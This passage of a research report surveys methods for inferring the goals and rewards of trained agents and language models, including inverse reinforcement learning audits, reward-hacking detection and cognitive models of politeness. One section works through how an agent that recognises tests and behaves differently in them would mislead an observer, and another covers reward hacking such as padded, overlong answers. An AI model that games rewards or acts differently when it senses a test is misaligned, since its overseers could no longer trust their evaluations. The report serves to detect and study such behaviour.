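The observer can therefore recover differences in reward by learning to tell the two models' replies apart. For example, if training makes a polite reply four times as likely and a rude one half as likely, the polite reply's reward is higher than the rude one's by κ × log 8, or about 2.1κ.

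This approach infers only what training changed. If the models before and after training avoid insults equally, the inferred reward won't reflect that behaviour. This omission could matter, since Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from earlier training. The inferred reward also includes any side effects of training, such as longer replies.

#### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, reinforcement learning had made the models less toxic, and the known reward was a toxicity classifier's score. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features of the reply, taken from the model's own internal representation of the text. The likelihood has the form given above, and variational inference gives a Gaussian posterior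 over the weights.

| Measure | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Replies correctly attributed to the new model, in pairs | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Average calibration error for pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| Chance of ranking a non-toxic text above a toxic one | 83.2% | 91.6% |

For models trained to be helpful, the attribution rates were 72.5% and 72.9%. The calibration errors were low, so the stated probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. But these probabilities are about which model wrote a reply, not about the reward weights. The toxicity classifier is a separate neural network, so there are no true reward weights to compare with the posterior.

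Bou and colleagues also divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each as the prior for the next. The posterior became much narrower than after a single round, although the attribution rate stayed about the same (75.2% compared with 76.0%). They interpret the narrowing as reduced ambiguity. But with exact Bayesian updating, five rounds give the same posterior as one analysis of all the data, so the narrowing must come from extra data or the approximation. A narrow posterior can also be wrong if the behaviour model is misspecified.

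The most informative test was to retrain the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote sensible replies and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real classifier. An attribution rate can therefore hide errors that become serious once someone optimizes the inferred reward.

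The posterior also helped detect unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the uncertainty of the inferred reward distinguished the affected replies from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a reply's distance from the training data, which is less impressive than it looks because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features whether or not the weights are right.

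#### IR³

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network as the reward function and looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the developers wanted. The network learns to pick out the new model's reply from a set that also contains four replies from the original model. This is maximum-entropy IRL, but it gives a single reward function instead of a posterior.

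Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters were trained on five known reward models. The inferred rewards ranked replies similarly to the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreement on 84% to 88% of pairs. New models trained on the inferred rewards were nearly as good as the original models. GPT-4 chose the new models' replies over the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder to find out what the inferred reward depends on. This network breaks the reward network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward is then a sum of the features' contributions. A feature counts as suspicious if it adds to the reward in known examples of hacking and its average contribution there is at least two standard deviations above normal. In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, 22 features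 met this test, and they corresponded to wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. Across three kinds of hacking, the features distinguished hacked from normal replies with scores of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simpler indicators.

The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is better at explaining a known problem than at discovering an unknown goal. The high correlations also come from cases in which training mostly instilled the intended reward, so they do not show how well the method would work on a model that had learned a proxy.

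### A cognitive model of polite replies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, 2025) chose a small family of goals with clear meanings. They asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that the speaker privately gave one star out of five. The models picked from eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

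The cognitive model, which psychologists developed for human speech, gives each description u a probability proportional to

exp(α × [ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × image]).

Information measures how well a listener could infer the true rating from u. Kindness is higher when the listener infers a better rating. Image measures how well u makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Another parameter sets that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. α plays the role of β. Murthy and colleagues sampled the posterior over all these parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

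The commercial models they tested included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT from 2024 and 2025. Versions that reasoned briefly before answering projected more honesty, with the balance parameter about 0.2 higher. The researchers also followed two open models through eight training set-ups. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm. Earlier training had a lasting effect, as it did in the maze agents.

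Nobody knows the true weights of these models, so the study cannot measure how accurate its estimates are. It reports two weaker checks instead. On new data, the fitted parameters had half the squared error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 compared with 0.06), but random parameters are an easy baseline to beat. Instructing the models to be informative or to make someone feel good also moved the estimates in the expected directions.

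A language model's choices can also reflect habits unrelated to its values, such as favouring the first option in a list. Murthy and colleagues randomized the order of the options to cancel out the effect of position. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead infers a model's preferences together with the parameters of its imperfect decision-making, much as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did with rewards and β.

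### Which methods these studies use

The table classifies the main studies.

| Study | Agents | What it infers | Method | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Planning programs | One of 90 combinations of goals | Amortized proposals corrected by an explicit likelihood | True goals |
| Brown and Young | 298 maze agents | Values of objects | Model fitting | Choices in held-out pairs |
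| Bou and colleagues | Language models | Weights on text features | Bayesian IRL | Training reward |
| Beigi and colleagues | Language models | A reward network | Maximum-entropy IRL | Training reward |
| Murthy and colleagues | Language models | Weights on three social goals | Model fitting with an explicit likelihood | None |

None of the studies of trained agents in the table uses SBI. A brief search in October 2026 found no study that applies amortized SBI to a language model, or to a trained policy whose goal was uncertain, but the search was too small to rule one out. The network by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, comes close, but it gives a single estimate, and its test agents came from the same kind of population as its training data.

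### Why language models are difficult

#### No agreed simulator

Applying SBI to a language model would require many models with known and varied goals, and training each one separately would be a huge task. Beigi and colleagues used five reward models, and Murthy and colleagues used eight training set-ups, both far fewer than SBI normally requires.

An easier way to produce a population would be to give one model thousands of different instructions about what to value, much as a shared policy takes its goal as an input. But a model instructed to be kind may behave differently from one trained to be kind. Murthy and colleagues found that instructions shifted models' estimated weights much more sharply than they shifted people's, so most of the population might have exaggerated values.

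*SimHack* (2026) simulates reinforcement learning in language models without training them. For each prompt, its simulator stores the probabilities that a reply will be correct, a hack or something else. It repeatedly samples replies and updates these probabilities using rules learned from a few real training runs. This could help to predict when hacking will appear, but the simulator has no goal parameters, and models with quite different goals could have the same three probabilities.

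#### Goals that depend on the context

The methods in this report mostly assume that an agent has one set of goal parameters. A language model's apparent goals can change with its instructions, so an estimate applies only to the model with a particular prompt. If honesty has a weight of 0.9 with one prompt and 0.1 with another, a single weight fitted to both may come out near 0.5, which is wrong for both prompts.

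*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one ranking of the options may not be enough to predict a model's preferences. An observer can allow for this by giving each context its own parameters, with a prior that keeps them fairly similar across contexts. If the estimates still differ widely, it is more useful to ask how the context changes them. This requires more data and gives little guidance about contexts unlike any in the record.

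#### Behaviour that changes under test

A more troubling case is an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a delivery agent always recognises tests and gives time a weight of 0.2 during them, but 0.8 in normal use. In tests, it behaves exactly like an agent whose weight is always 0.2. If an observer initially gives a 10% probability to the agent that changes its weight and 90% to the consistent one, those probabilities will be the same after a million tests.

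An observer can easily misread an agent that occasionally fails to recognise a test. If the agent misses one test in ten, with β = 2 as before, it takes the short route in about 29% of test deliveries in situation A. An agent with a constant weight of 0.27 would do the same, so an observer who assumes a single weight will infer 0.27 and expect the same 29% in normal use, but the agent actually takes the short route 77% of the time there.

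Letting the simulated agent recognise tests widens the posterior but cannot settle the question without records of normal use. The observer should compare test results with ordinary logs from similar situations, and make tests hard to distinguish from real tasks. A difference in behaviour between the two does not prove that the agent recognised the tests, because any cue that differs between them could have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), cited by Brown and Young, report that common interventions can hide misaligned behaviour behind contextual triggers. If so, good results in one set of contexts are weak evidence about behaviour in others.

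### Whether an inferred goal is real

Predicting an agent's behaviour accurately does not show that the agent represents the inferred goal. A maze agent that prefers crosses might assign a value to each object and compare them, or it might assign no values and simply turn towards certain patterns of pixels. The same scores could fit either mechanism. Brown and Young chose their ten latent variables to predict choices, and a good fit does not show that anything in the agent's network corresponds to them.

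The sparse autoencoder in *IR³* does not show that the language model represents a goal either, because the features it finds belong to the reward network that Beigi and colleagues trained, not to the language model they were studying. To show that an agent represents a goal, researchers have to examine the agent's own network and, ideally, change the suspected goal representation to see whether the behaviour changes too. Brown and Young cite Mini and colleagues (2023), who found circuits related to motivation inside a maze-solving agent.

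One reply is that goal inference need not claim anything about internal representations. We can treat a system as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it will do, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) gives a mathematical account of when such descriptions apply. It attributes beliefs together with goals, and notes that no IRL method infers an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone. Doing so would probably take too much computation.

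On this view, we test an inferred goal by checking whether it predicts behaviour that we did not use to infer it. The object scores passed this test, predicting about 90% of the held-out choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets up a similar test for beliefs. It infers a language model's hidden belief about a case from the model's responses to some instructions, then uses that belief to predict the model's response to another instruction.

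An observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour might not need to infer its goals. Schwarzer and colleagues also define a version of their method that learns to predict an agent's intended actions directly, without a reward function. A goal is still useful if it predicts more behaviour from less information. The maze agents' 24 object scores summarize choices between 276 pairs of objects, and a reward function can be combined with a new maze to work out a route that the agent has never taken.

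The predictive reply is weakest in situations unlike any that developers have tested, which is where they most want an answer. An agent that compares values and one that turns towards familiar patterns may behave alike in thousands of small mazes but differ in a large one where the object starts out of sight. A developer who wants to remove a goal also needs to know what produces the behaviour. Someone who relies on prediction alone should therefore state which situations the claim covers and how often the predictions were right in those situations.
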